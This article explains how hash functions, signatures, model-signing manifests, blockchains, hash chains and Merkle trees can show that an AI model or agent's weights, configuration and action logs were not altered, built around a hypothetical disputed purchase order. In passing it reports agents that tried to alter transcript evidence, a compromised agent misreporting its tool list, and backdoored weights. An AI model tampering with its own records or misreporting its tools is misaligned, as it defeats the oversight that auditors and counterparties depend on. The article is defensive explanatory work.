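# Using distributed ledgers to verify the integrity of AI models and agents

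## Model state, agent state and the tools for checking them

A distributed ledger is a record that many computers hold in identical copies, under rules that make it hard for any single participant to rewrite old entries. The best-known kind is the blockchain, familiar to most people from cryptocurrencies. Some researchers want to use ledgers to show that an AI system is still the one that was tested or approved, and that nobody has tampered with the record of what it did. Much of the recent work concerns AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them send messages, edit databases or place orders without a person carrying out each step.

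Someone computes a fingerprint, a few dozen bytes long, of a model file or a log and publishes it on a ledger that the file's owner does not control. Anyone who has the file can later recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one, but it is harder to work out how much a match proves.

### A disputed order

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer has a purchasing agent that compares quotes, writes to suppliers and places orders. The agent runs on a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model, meaning the developer lets anyone download it. The agent's software logs one action per second, or 86,400 entries a day and about 31.5 million a year. In March the agent orders pumps, and in June the supplier sends an invoice for 4,000. The manufacturer replies that its agent ordered 400 and produces a log entry with that number.

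The supplier has good reason to doubt the entry, because the company wrote the log, stores it, and saves a lot of money if the number is 400. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for agent logs, starts from a similar dispute. Two organisations disagree about whether an agent had authority to act, and a third party must check the record without trusting either of them.

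### What counts as state

State means everything that determines how a model or agent behaves at a given moment. Most of a model's state, by size, is its weights, the numbers set during training. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes. The output also depends on the tokenizer, the settings and the serving code. The tokenizer splits text into the units the model reads, so the same weights receive different input if the tokenizer changes. Settings control, for example, how random the choice of each next unit is. Serving code loads the weights and runs the arithmetic, and a change to it can alter the output or replace it entirely.

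An agent adds a system prompt to the model, containing the standing instructions that the model receives before each task. It also has tools, each with a description that the model reads and code that does the work, and usually a memory, where it keeps notes and documents between tasks. All of this is tiny compared with the weights, and much easier to change in order to produce a particular behaviour. Someone who wanted the purchasing agent to favour one supplier might only need to add one sentence to the system prompt, rather than retrain a 140-gigabyte model.

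The action log is mainly a record of the past, but an agent that reads its earlier entries will also act on them, so the log can influence its behaviour. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists what a run can leave behind: instructions, search queries and the documents they returned, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, messages between agents, actions and final answers.

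In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each log entry records the action the model proposed, the rules the software checked, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also records the sources the agent consulted, the code versions, and the identity of any other agent that delegated the task. Recording the proposal separately from the command matters for the pump order because the model may have proposed 400 while a faulty ordering tool sent 4,000. A log with a single quantity field could not distinguish that case from a correct order for 400.

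Few existing systems seem to protect such logs. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of tamper-evident traces, which are records built so that later changes can be detected. They gathered those works by following citations from fifteen starting points, so they may well have missed protected systems.

### Who might change it

Bindschaedler and colleagues model an outside attacker who takes over the agent's host machine at some time *t*. From then on, the attacker can edit, delete or reorder existing log entries, or show different versions of the log to different people, which is called equivocation or forking. The attacker can also write new entries that are false from the start. The design can preserve the history from before *t*, but it offers no protection against these false entries.

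An insider can tamper with an agent without breaking in. For example, a purchasing manager with a password could change the system prompt on Monday, let the agent place a few orders with a friend's firm, and restore the old text on Friday. An inspection of the agent the following week would find nothing wrong. Catching this requires knowing what the prompt was when the orders were placed, so a check on state has to cover a period of time.

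These proposals differ from ordinary monitoring in treating the operator, the party that runs the agent and normally controls its logs, as the adversary. Commercial tools for monitoring agents help a cooperative operator find faults. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that such tools are designed for a single party that both produces and reads the records, and that they leave the records open to change. That is reasonable for debugging but of no use to the pump supplier, because the operator is its counterparty.

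The agent itself also belongs on the list. It writes to its own memory by design, and if its tools include general access to the machine, it may be able to reach the log files too. Investigators of a 2026 security incident reported that agents had tried to alter transcript evidence. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) therefore argues for keeping records outside the environment that agents can influence. An append-only log on the company's own servers is not enough. Brömme notes that it may give evidence of tampering, but everyone who relies on it still has to trust the operator.

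### Hash functions

A cryptographic hash function takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length called the digest, which is the fingerprint in the recipe above. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is one word or 140 gigabytes of weights. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing one bit of the input changes about half the digest's bits.

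Two different inputs with the same digest form a collision. A 256-bit hash function must have collisions, because it has only 2<sup>256</sup> possible digests and there is no limit to the number of possible inputs. The function is collision resistant if nobody can feasibly find one. For a sound function, the best general method is to hash inputs until two digests match, which takes around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. Finding a second input that matches a digest fixed in advance takes around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts.

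The gap between those two numbers matters because an outsider has a harder task than the company. An outsider who wants to swap the company's model for a doctored one has to match a digest that already exists. The company writes the data itself, so if it could find collisions of a suitable form, it could prepare two versions of a log entry with the same digest, one for 400 pumps and one for 4,000. It could then publish the digest in March and produce whichever version suited it in June. A hash function may therefore still protect against outsiders when it no longer protects against the company. The older function MD5 is in roughly this condition, since producing collisions takes little computation but matching a given digest is still impractical.

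SHA-256 has no such known weakness. Brömme noted in September 2026 that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still approved it. His own examples use the longer SHA-512 as a cautious choice for records that must last.

A published digest is a simple form of commitment, a value that binds its maker to some data without revealing the data. Hashing uses no secret, so anyone who can change a file can also compute its new digest and, if the old digest is stored in the same folder, replace that too. Comparing a file's digest with a reference digest is therefore useful only if the adversary cannot overwrite the reference. A ledger is one possible place to store it.

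### Digital signatures

To make digital signatures, a signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. The signer computes a short value from the private key and the digest of a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the value fits the message. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly those bytes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that web browsers use the same method to check that a site is authentic.

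In the pump dispute, a signature could be more useful than any ledger. If the order reached the supplier with the company's signature on it, the supplier can produce it, and the company has to explain how the number 4,000 came to be signed with its key. A signature on the company's own log is much weaker evidence, because the company holds the key and can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original. The signature alone doesn't prove when the log was signed.

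Signatures also have a limited life, which looks shorter in late 2026 than it did before. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but they described no immediate threat to the public and said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Both now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027; they had earlier allowed several years for the move.

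*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing the signature algorithms that a quantum computer could break. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency then urged operators of national security systems to speed up and to build systems whose algorithms can be replaced. The advice to make algorithms replaceable may stay useful for longer. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, lost much of its strength in July 2026 to an attack that Anthropic found with its own model, although no production system was at risk.

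Disputes over records can arise years after the event. If a type of signature becomes forgeable in 2029, a signature dated 2026 no longer shows who made it, unless there is separate proof that it already existed in 2026. A dated ledger entry can provide that proof, provided the ledger itself has remained secure.

### Blockchains

In a blockchain, computers called nodes gather new entries, or transactions, into blocks. Each block contains the digest of the block before it. Altering an old transaction changes its block's digest, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next block. Updating the stored digest changes the next block's own digest, and so on up to the latest block. Every node with an unaltered copy can detect the change.

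The nodes also need a rule, called the consensus model, for agreeing on which block comes next. Under proof of work, nodes compete by spending computing power. Under proof of stake, they put up money that they can lose if they cheat. Under proof of authority, known participants choose the next block. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a NIST introduction, covers these and several other models. The security of old entries depends on the assumption that no one party or coalition can gain control of this process.

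Many blockchains can also hold smart contracts, which are programs that all the nodes run in the same way. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote one for agent logs that is only about thirty lines long. It stores a 32-byte digest, a pointer to the previous one, the sender's address and the time of the block. A smart contract can use only data that is already on the chain or that somebody sends to it. It cannot read the company's server, so it will store the digest of a false log just as it would that of a true one.

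Blockchains differ in who may take part. Route Fifty's *NIST examines blockchain misconceptions* (2018) lists the belief that no one controls a blockchain as a common mistake. Anyone can join a public, or permissionless, chain, but on a permissioned chain someone decides who may read and write. If the manufacturer and its subsidiaries ran every node of a permissioned chain, they could agree to rewrite it, and the supplier would be no better off than with an ordinary database. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore prefer public chains, and keep permissioned ones for cheaper uses in which no outsider will need to settle a dispute. That seems a little too strict. A permissioned chain with nodes at the supplier, an auditor and a trade association could work well here, provided the parties had set it up before the dispute began.

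Public chains depend on signatures too. Ethereum, the largest chain for smart contracts, uses ECDSA signatures for its users' transactions and BLS signatures for the votes of the nodes that agree on blocks. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) reports that a proposed upgrade would replace both schemes, and that the result behind Drake's warning is not practical today.

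Two further tools check what a machine did rather than what someone stored. In remote attestation, a machine's hardware signs a report of the software the machine has loaded, and someone elsewhere can check that report. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a stated computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs.

### Five questions in one dispute

"Can we trust the agent's record?" sounds like one question. The supplier's lawyer would do better to ask five:

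1. Are these the same bytes?
2. Was the log altered?
3. Did the log capture what happened?
4. Did this model produce this output?
5. Was the behaviour acceptable?

A ledger directly helps check only the first two. Suppose the company gives an expert a copy of the model and says it ran in March. If a digest of the weights was recorded on a ledger in March, the expert can hash the copy and compare the two. A match is very strong evidence that the file existed in exactly this form by the date of the ledger entry. Brömme claims no more than that, and lists authorship, authorization, truthfulness and correctness among the things a match does not establish. The same comparison works for the log, but it cannot detect a change the company made to an entry before publishing any digest that covers it.

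Whether a log captures what happened depends on how its entries were created, and careful storage cannot fix errors or omissions made at that stage. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that every event will. If the agent raised the order to 4,000 through a channel that bypassed the recorder, the log would pass every integrity check and still be wrong about the pumps. Brömme describes a worse case, in which a compromised logging system suppresses the real message and publishes the digest of a harmless substitute.

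The ledger also doesn't establish which model produced an output, because a digest of the weights shows only that the company had the file. The operator could have sent the agent's requests to a smaller model to save money, or an employee could have typed the order by hand, and the digest would be the same.

Even if the model is the right one, the log is complete and accurate, and the agent did order 4,000 pumps, the company may still say that it should not have to pay. Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced a decision from what supports it, and note that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. For example, the agent may have read a forged stock report and ordered ten times too many pumps. A perfect log would contain the forged report, the reasonable-looking order that followed and a manager's approval, but the two firms would still have to argue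 about who bears the loss.

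## Hashing a model's weights and an agent's configuration

The expert in the pump dispute can compare the company's copy of the model with a ledger entry only if both sides hash the same files in the same way. A model of this size is usually a folder of files. *change default shard size to 1GB* (Schrock, 2025), an edit to model-signing software, gives 5 GB as the default file size on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. At that size, the company's 140 GB of weights would fill 28 files, alongside the tokenizer and some configuration files.

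### From a folder to one digest

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing such folders, called OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its parts. A signer goes through five steps:

1. List the files in the model's folder.
2. Hash each file, normally with SHA-256.
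3. Write a manifest, which pairs each file's path with its digest.
4. Put the manifest into a fixed byte format and sign it.
5. Save the manifest and signature together in a small separate file, leaving the model files untouched.

A ledger entry should be shorter than a manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests also computing a single digest for the whole model. The company could publish that 32-byte digest in March. In June the expert would check the manifest's signature, hash the files again and compare every result with the list. In a demonstration in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the user signs a model, deletes one configuration file and runs the check again, which fails.

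Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat points out that users could then mix files from different releases. The company could put January's tokenizer next to March's weights, and both signatures would be valid even though nobody had tested the combination. Hashing the whole folder as one block prevents mixing, but a one-line change to a configuration file means reading all 140 GB again. With a manifest, the signer hashes only the changed file and signs a new list.

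Hashing is the slowest step, and the time grows in proportion to the model's size on disk, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the documentation of the program that implements OMS. (Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software.) Speeds vary between processors, but at an assumed 500 MB per second, one core would need 280 seconds to hash 140 GB. SHA-256 works through its input in order, so extra cores cannot speed up the hashing of a single file, but they can hash different files at once. Sixteen cores would finish the 28 files in about 20 seconds if the storage could deliver 8 GB per second, which many drives cannot.

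The program can also split large files into chunks (shards) and hash each one separately. This would make little difference for the 28 files, but if the weights were in one 140 GB file, 1 GB shards would cut the time on sixteen cores from 280 seconds to about 18. Very small shards make the manifest long. Schrock raised the default size from about 1 MB to 1 GB, which made hashing 5% to 87% faster in tests and shrank the manifest by 99.9%. For the company's model, the manifest would shrink from 140,000 digests to 140.

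Separate digests also allow partial checks. CoSAI gives the example of a site that offers one model in several file formats, where a user needs to check only the format they downloaded. If a check fails, the expert can also see which file or shard differs. However, spot checks are a poor way to find tampering. Someone who re-hashes ten randomly chosen shards out of the 140 has a 1 in 14 chance of catching a change confined to one shard.

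### What the signature covers, and who uses it

An OMS signature covers the names and contents of the listed files. By default the program skips files that belong to Git, a version-control system, and the signer can exclude others. Sigstore's *Releases* shows that version 1.1.0 began recording the excluded files in the signature and added an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This option is convenient when someone has added a harmless note, but risky if the serving code loads any file it finds there. The release notes also list a bug, since fixed, that could make the command-line program report success after a failed check.

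The signature covers the serving code only if that code is in the folder, and it doesn't cover anything the operator adds later, such as a system prompt. It also isn't evidence of the model's quality. CoSAI's paper allows signers to attach claims about a model, such as a test score, but the signature shows only who made the claim.

Signers can use their own private key or a certificate, which is a signed document that ties a public key to an identity. They can also log in to Sigstore, which issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model and records the event in a public log. Short-lived certificates are meant to limit the damage from stolen credentials, but Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that turned one stolen login token into permanent signing access. Even without such a flaw, a thief can sign while a stolen token still works. Nesbitt's *Signing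 and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) explains that when someone uploads a release to a software package site with a stolen token, it gets the same registry signature as a genuine release.

The largest known user of OMS is probably NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One of them is a 131 GB version of Llama 3.1, close in size to the manufacturer's model. Elsewhere adoption looks more tentative:

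- IBM's *Signature verification* tells users how to check the company's Granite models, but labels model signing experimental.
- Red Hat's *Model Transparency* is a technology preview of the signing program.
- OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, in which the site signed models during upload under the uploader's identity.

In an undated post, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean proposed such a feature for Hugging Face, which didn't have one at the time. Publishers can still upload their own signature file next to the model.

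In the pump dispute, a signature from the model's developer would be stronger evidence than one from the manufacturer, because the developer has no stake in the invoice. If the company's files match the developer's signed manifest, the company cannot have altered them. The ledger entry also shows that the company had committed to those files by March.

### Why a match is exact and brittle

If the check fails, the expert knows that the two copies differ, but not whether the difference is harmless or serious. Many operators quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. At 4 bits per weight, the company's model would shrink from 140 GB to about 35 GB. It would usually give similar answers, but its weight files would have entirely different digests. Converting the model to another file format also changes the digests, as does re-sharding it into 14 files of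 10 GB, although re-sharding changes none of the weights.

A failed check is therefore weak evidence of misconduct. CoSAI proposes that whoever quantizes or fine-tunes a model sign the new version too. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, counts quantization among the stages at which someone could tamper with a model. The draft proposes an unbroken chain of cryptographic evidence from the training data to the model's outputs. If the company used a conversion program that always gives the same output for the same input, the expert could also run it on the signed original and compare the result with the company's copy.

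Hashing the weights by their place in the network, instead of by file, would solve the re-sharding problem. Sigstore's program cannot do this yet, but its documentation mentions hashing individual tensors (the named blocks of numbers that make up a model) as a possible later feature. Quantization would still change every digest, because it changes the numbers.

The opposite error, trusting a bad file because its hash matches, is more dangerous. A pinned hash doesn't show whether the bytes "were ever the right bytes" (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). Suppose that in February a dishonest manager retrains the purchasing model to favour a friend's firm, and in March the company hashes the altered files and publishes the digest. The files will match the ledger from then on.

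Google, which helped to develop the signing program, says that signing lets users trust a model, assuming nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. It describes attacks that range from slight changes in the weights to backdoors, which are new behaviours that only particular inputs trigger. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well as at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so a model altered before then would still carry a valid signature.

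In the manager's case, the developer's signed manifest would expose the altered weights, as long as the company claimed to be running the original model. If the company had openly fine-tuned the model for purchasing, the files would not match the manifest even if nobody had tampered with them, so the expert would have to examine how the company trained its version.

### Hashing an agent's configuration

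The rest of an agent's configuration is small enough to hash in a fraction of a second. The difficulty is deciding what to include. For the purchasing agent, a useful record would have at least these fields:

| Field | What goes into the record | What can still change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The exact text | Text that other software adds for each task |
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and accepted inputs | What the tool does when called |
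| Code versions | Digests of the agent's software and its tools | Remote services that the code calls |
| Permissions | Accounts, spending limits and approval rules | Rules kept in another system |
| Model | Digest of the manifest, or the provider's name for the model | Weights on a provider's servers |
| Settings | Values such as the randomness of the output | Defaults that the serving code fills in |

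Memory changes as the agent works, so it needs dated records of its own, and an intact memory can still contain planted falsehoods.

Software often stores such records as JSON, a text format made of named fields. Here are two JSON versions of one permission:

```
{"tool":"place_order","max_quantity":500}
{"max_quantity": 500, "tool": "place_order"}
```

A program reads the same tool and the same limit from either line, but the bytes differ in order and spacing, so the digests differ too. If the company updated its software between March and June and the new version wrote fields in a different order, a configuration with unchanged settings would fail the check.

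Canonical serialization prevents this by fixing one way to turn a record into bytes. A typical rule sorts the fields by name, removes the spaces between them and allows only one way to write each number, so that 500 never appears as 500.0. The rule must not change the prompt's text, since its spaces and line breaks are part of the model's input. It should also preserve the order of the tools if the model receives them in that order, because reordering them could change its behavior.

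The rule should also reject duplicate fields. If a record contains "max_quantity" twice, with 500 first and 5,000 second, some programs keep the first value and others the last. An auditor's software could then read a limit of 500 while the ordering tool used 5,000, even though both hashed identical bytes.

### Binding an agent to its tools

An archived digest helps after something has gone wrong. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) instead proposes checking a digest whenever an agent requests access. In Zhou's example, an agent approved to write code and run tests later acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. An ordinary certificate would stay valid because it identifies the agent but doesn't record its capabilities.

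Zhou's capability-bound certificate adds a digest of the agent's tools:

*H* = SHA-256(canonical(all tools' *id*, *version*, *h*, *P*))

Here *h* is a digest for the tool itself and *P* is its set of permissions. The verifier first checks the signatures from the certificate back to a trusted issuer. It then recomputes *H* from the agent's current tools and refuses access unless it matches the value in the certificate. Finally, it checks that the agent is allowed to use the requested credential and that nobody has revoked the certificate. Adding the browser changes *H*, so the agent loses access until a person or organisation approves the new set. Zhou measured about 97 microseconds for the basic version of this check. A version that lets an agent prove facts about its tools without revealing the full list took 13.8 milliseconds.

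The comparison depends on an accurate list of current tools. In the more private version, the agent computes *H* itself, so a compromised agent could compute it from the approved list while using other tools. A safer design would have separate software compile the list and require every tool call to pass through that software.

The certificate also leaves out much of the agent's state. Zhou excludes memories and preferences because they change too often, and the listed fields don't include the system prompt. A purchasing manager could rewrite the prompt on Monday and restore it on Friday without affecting the certificate. Adding a digest of the prompt would fix that, but the company would need a new certificate after every edit. This seems worth the trouble for a purchasing agent that can spend a lot of money.

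### What a provider's interface hides

For an open-source tool, *h* is the digest of the source code. For a closed tool, Zhou uses the digest of its public description (name, version, and input and output format). The vendor of a closed stock-checking service could therefore rewrite it completely without changing that digest.

The same problem arises when a company uses a model over the internet. Zhou's certificate identifies a model by provider, name and version, because a customer usually has nothing else to record. The provider could quantize the weights, change the serving code or add instructions while keeping the name. The customer cannot hash files on the provider's server, but can save each request and response, along with the version the provider reported.

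This difficulty remains even when the weights are open. If the manufacturer rented its 70-billion-parameter model from a hosting firm, the expert could download the developer's release and verify it in full, but the host might have run a 4-bit copy. A signed digest from the host would at least commit the host to a particular version. If the host turned out to have served a different version, the supplier could prove that the host's signed statement was false.

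### Files on disk and weights in memory

Even a company that runs its own model hashes the files on disk, while the server computes answers from a copy of the weights in memory, which it may have loaded weeks earlier. An employee could start the server with doctored weights and then restore the original files. Every later check of the disk would succeed, and the server would keep using the doctored weights until someone restarted it.

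CoSAI recommends checking the signature immediately before the server loads the model. This gives an attacker less time to swap the file, but the server may still read it twice, once to hash it and once to load it, and the swap could happen between the two reads. Hashing the bytes as they enter memory would be safer.

Verifying the weights by hashing memory after loading is difficult because ordinary software often changes the weights as it loads them. It may reduce their precision, divide them among several processors or merge in the results of fine-tuning. The bytes in memory then match no file in the manifest, even though nobody has tampered with them. Checking loaded weights therefore requires other methods, some of which rely on special hardware.

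A newer proposal, Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, describes Weight Custody Manifests, which set the conditions for giving a customer's server access to a provider's confidential weights. The server must first show that it runs an approved serving program. The scheme is designed to protect the provider's weights from its customers, so it would be of little use for an open-weight model like the manufacturer's, which anyone can download and load with any software.

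## How hash chains and Merkle trees expose changes to a log

A model's files can stay the same for months, so the manufacturer could publish one digest in March and an expert could still use it in June. But the purchasing agent's log grows by a record every second. Each new record changes the digest of the whole log file, so a comparison with yesterday's digest fails even if nobody has changed yesterday's records. Hash chains and Merkle trees let outsiders check that the old records are still there and unchanged as the log grows.

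### Linked timestamps

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts from the way inventors prove when they had an idea. An inventor writes dated entries in a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and leaves no page blank, so that later tampering leaves visible damage. Tampering with a digital file leaves no such damage, so a simple substitute is a service that receives a document's digest, adds the date, signs both and sends them back. The document stays private and the service needs no archive, but a dishonest service could still sign a false date.

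Haber and Stornetta's solution was to make each certificate depend on earlier ones. The *n*th certificate has this form:

*C<sub>n</sub>* = (*n*, *t<sub>n</sub>*, *id<sub>n</sub>*, *y<sub>n</sub>*, *L<sub>n</sub>*)

Here *t<sub>n</sub>* is the time, *id<sub>n</sub>* identifies the client and *y<sub>n</sub>* is the document's digest. The last item, *L<sub>n</sub>*, contains the time, client and digest from the previous request, and a hash of the previous certificate's *L*. The service also tells each client who made the next request.

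Suppose the manufacturer persuades the service in June to date a new document to March. Other clients already hold the certificates that the service issued just after that moment in March, and those certificates don't include the new document's digest. The service also can't give a document a future date, because the certificate would have to include requests that nobody has made yet. A sceptic can check a date by asking the next client for its certificate, then the client after that, and so on. The service could then cheat only by forging a chain of certificates longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

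A second scheme in the same paper needs no central service. The document's digest determines a random-looking selection of *k* users, and each of them signs the digest with the time. If one user in ten is dishonest and *k* is 20, a forger would have to try about 10<sup>20</sup> digests to find one that selects only dishonest users.

Haber and Stornetta also recommended timestamping business documents routinely, so that by the time a company learns which ones are incriminating, it is too late to change them. In the pump example, nobody at the manufacturer had reason in March to think that the order would matter more than the day's other 86,399 entries. To save money, the company could timestamp only a daily list of digests.

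### A chain of five records

A hash chain applies the same idea to a single log. Each record's digest covers the record and the digest before it:

*h<sub>i</sub>* = H(*e<sub>i</sub>* || *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

In this rule, *e<sub>i</sub>* is record *i* as bytes, || joins two strings end to end, and *h*<sub>0</sub> is a fixed starting value.

SHA-256 is tedious to compute by hand, so the example below uses a toy hash. Each record is one number, and its digest is the remainder when (5 × the previous digest + the record) is divided by 97. The first record uses 0 as the previous digest.

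| Record | Meaning | Number | Digest | Digest if record 3 is 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quoted price per pump | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 2 | Pumps in stock | 310 | 85 | 85 |
| 3 | Pumps ordered | 4,000 | 60 | 49 |
| 4 | Days until delivery | 21 | 30 | 72 |
| 5 | Messages sent to the supplier | 6 | 59 | 75 |

Suppose an employee changes record 3 to 400 and nothing else. Someone checking the log from the top gets 52 and 85, which match the stored digests, then gets 49 where the log has 60, so the check fails at record 3. If the employee also replaces the 60 with 49, record 3 passes but record 4 fails, because the checker now gets 72 where the log has 30. Each repair moves the failure down one record, until the employee repairs record 5 and the whole log passes.

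### What the chain alone misses

Those repairs are quick. One processor core, hashing an assumed 500 MB per second, could rehash the agent's entire year of 800-byte records in about 50 seconds. In *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, Gutiérrez (2026) also warns, about a proposed log for AI agents that criticise each other's answers, that whoever controls the storage can rewrite the log from any entry onward. Gutiérrez adds that such a log isn't a blockchain unless it also has distributed consensus or external anchoring.

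In Gutiérrez's log, each agent also signs its own entries, but this helps expose changes made by the operator only if other organisations hold some of the keys.

The company could also delete records 3, 4 and 5. The shorter log ends at 85, passes every check, and looks exactly like the log of an agent that crashed before ordering anything.

Or the company could keep both versions. It could show the supplier the log that ends in 59 and show its auditor the one that ends in 75. Each version is valid by itself, so the supplier and the auditor can discover the deception only by comparing their last digests.

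All of these tricks fail if the supplier and the auditor both have a trustworthy note from March that reads "five records, last digest 59". The last digest, called the log head, commits to every record before it. A chain therefore exposes tampering only if somebody has kept a head where the company cannot change it, and only in the records that head covers. A head saved after record 2 would not reveal tampering with the pump order, because it covers only the first two records.

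The hash function also has to be strong. With the toy hash, the company could change record 3 to 400, then change record 5 from 6 to 87 and get 59 again. Finding such a replacement for record 5 would be infeasible with SHA-256.

Haber and Stornetta wrote in a later abstract, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, that security depends partly on "the reliable availability of certain hash values". Surety, a company that has used linked timestamps since 1995, has made such values available by publishing them in the New York Times. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with the then-current hash in the newspaper. To rewrite the chain unnoticed, Surety would also have to replace the old newspapers in homes and libraries.

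If someone later breaks the hash function, every timestamp that relies on it comes into doubt. Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper suggests renewing timestamps before that happens, by timestamping the old certificate again with a newer function.

### Keys that change after every record

Sending each new head somewhere safe requires a constant connection. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log for machines that contact a trusted computer only now and then, such as an electronic wallet that occasionally connects to a bank. Their method adds a secret key to the hash chain:

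1. At the start, the machine chooses a secret key, *A*<sub>0</sub>, and gives the trusted computer a copy.
2. For each record, the machine computes the next chain digest and uses the current key to make a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with that key can produce.
3. The machine then hashes the key to get the next one, *A*<sub>*j*+1</sub> = H(*A<sub>j</sub>*), and erases the old key.

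An attacker who breaks in after record *j* finds only the key for record *j* + 1. The attacker cannot run the hash backwards to recover earlier keys, and so cannot make a valid tag for a changed version of any earlier record. The trusted computer can derive every key from *A*<sub>0</sub> and check all the tags. The attacker can still delete records from the end, but cannot continue the log from the cut, because the next record would need one of the earlier keys. At the next contact, the trusted computer will see that the log stops without a proper closing record. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier records forward integrity.

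The method has a small gap, because an attacker who breaks in after the machine writes a record but before it replaces the key can still alter that record. The method also detects deletion but cannot prevent it, so Schneier and Kelsey recommend hardware that cannot erase what it has written, such as a printer.

Like Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, the method cannot keep out false records after the break-in, because the attacker has the current key and can give false records valid tags. An intruder could record a fake attack several hours after the real one, which might lead investigators to trust the records made between the two.

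The pump supplier's problem starts earlier, because the manufacturer has controlled the machine from the beginning and could have kept a copy of *A*<sub>0</sub>. Kelsey acknowledged in an email, quoted by Travis H. in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), that such logs work only if the logging machine is honest when it writes them. Changing keys would help against a hacker who gets into the log server in May and wants to alter the records from March, but it does very little against the manufacturer.

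Schneier and Kelsey's paper also describes a method that would suit the dispute better, in which machines that deal with each other exchange their latest chain digests and each records the other's in its own log. The manufacturer's agent could write the pump order into its log, then send the new digest to the supplier with the order. In June the supplier would have a digest from the time of the sale, without paying for a ledger. The two firms would only have to set this up before they started trading.

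### Merkle trees

To check one record in a chain against a much later head, the supplier would need every record in between, or at least their digests, even though most have nothing to do with pumps. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) used trees to reduce the storage and checking that linked timestamps require. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, also uses trees.

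A Merkle tree for the first four records looks like this:

```
              root = H(p || q)
              /              \
      p = H(a || b)      q = H(c || d)
       /       \          /       \
      a         b        c         d
  record 1  record 2  record 3  record 4
```

The letters *a* to *d* are the digests of the four records. If someone edits record 3, *c*, *q* and the root all change. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, illustrates the same effect with a four-record log.

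To prove that record 3 belongs under the root, the company gives the supplier record 3, *d* and *p*. The supplier hashes the record to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *q*, combines *p* with *q* to get a root, and compares that root with the one it saved earlier. This is called an inclusion proof, and for four records it needs two digests.

Each additional digest in the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so a proof of *k* digests is enough for 2<sup>*k*</sup> records. Since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576, a proof for one record in a tree of one million needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per SHA-256 digest. For the purchasing agent's 31.5 million records a year, a proof would need 25 digests, or 800 bytes. In a hash chain, the proof for a record from the middle of that year would need about 15.8 million digests, or roughly 500 MB.

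### Proving that a newer log extends an older one

An inclusion proof connects a record to one root. If the manufacturer kept two versions of its log, it could give a valid proof of 4,000 pumps from one and of 400 from the other. Given two roots, a consistency proof shows that the newer log still contains everything in the older one, in the same order.

In 2009, Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, worked through a log that grows from three records to seven. An auditor already has both roots, and the company sends five digests:

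- the joint digest of records 1 and 2
- the digest of record 3
- the digest of record 4
- the joint digest of records 5 and 6
- the digest of record 7

The auditor rebuilds the old root from the first two digests, leaving empty places for the records that did not exist yet, and then the new root from all five. If both results match, the first three records are the same in both logs, because the same two digests went into both roots. With SHA-256 the proof takes 160 bytes, and the auditor doesn't have to read any records. If the company had changed record 3, it could not find five digests that produce both roots without breaking the hash function.

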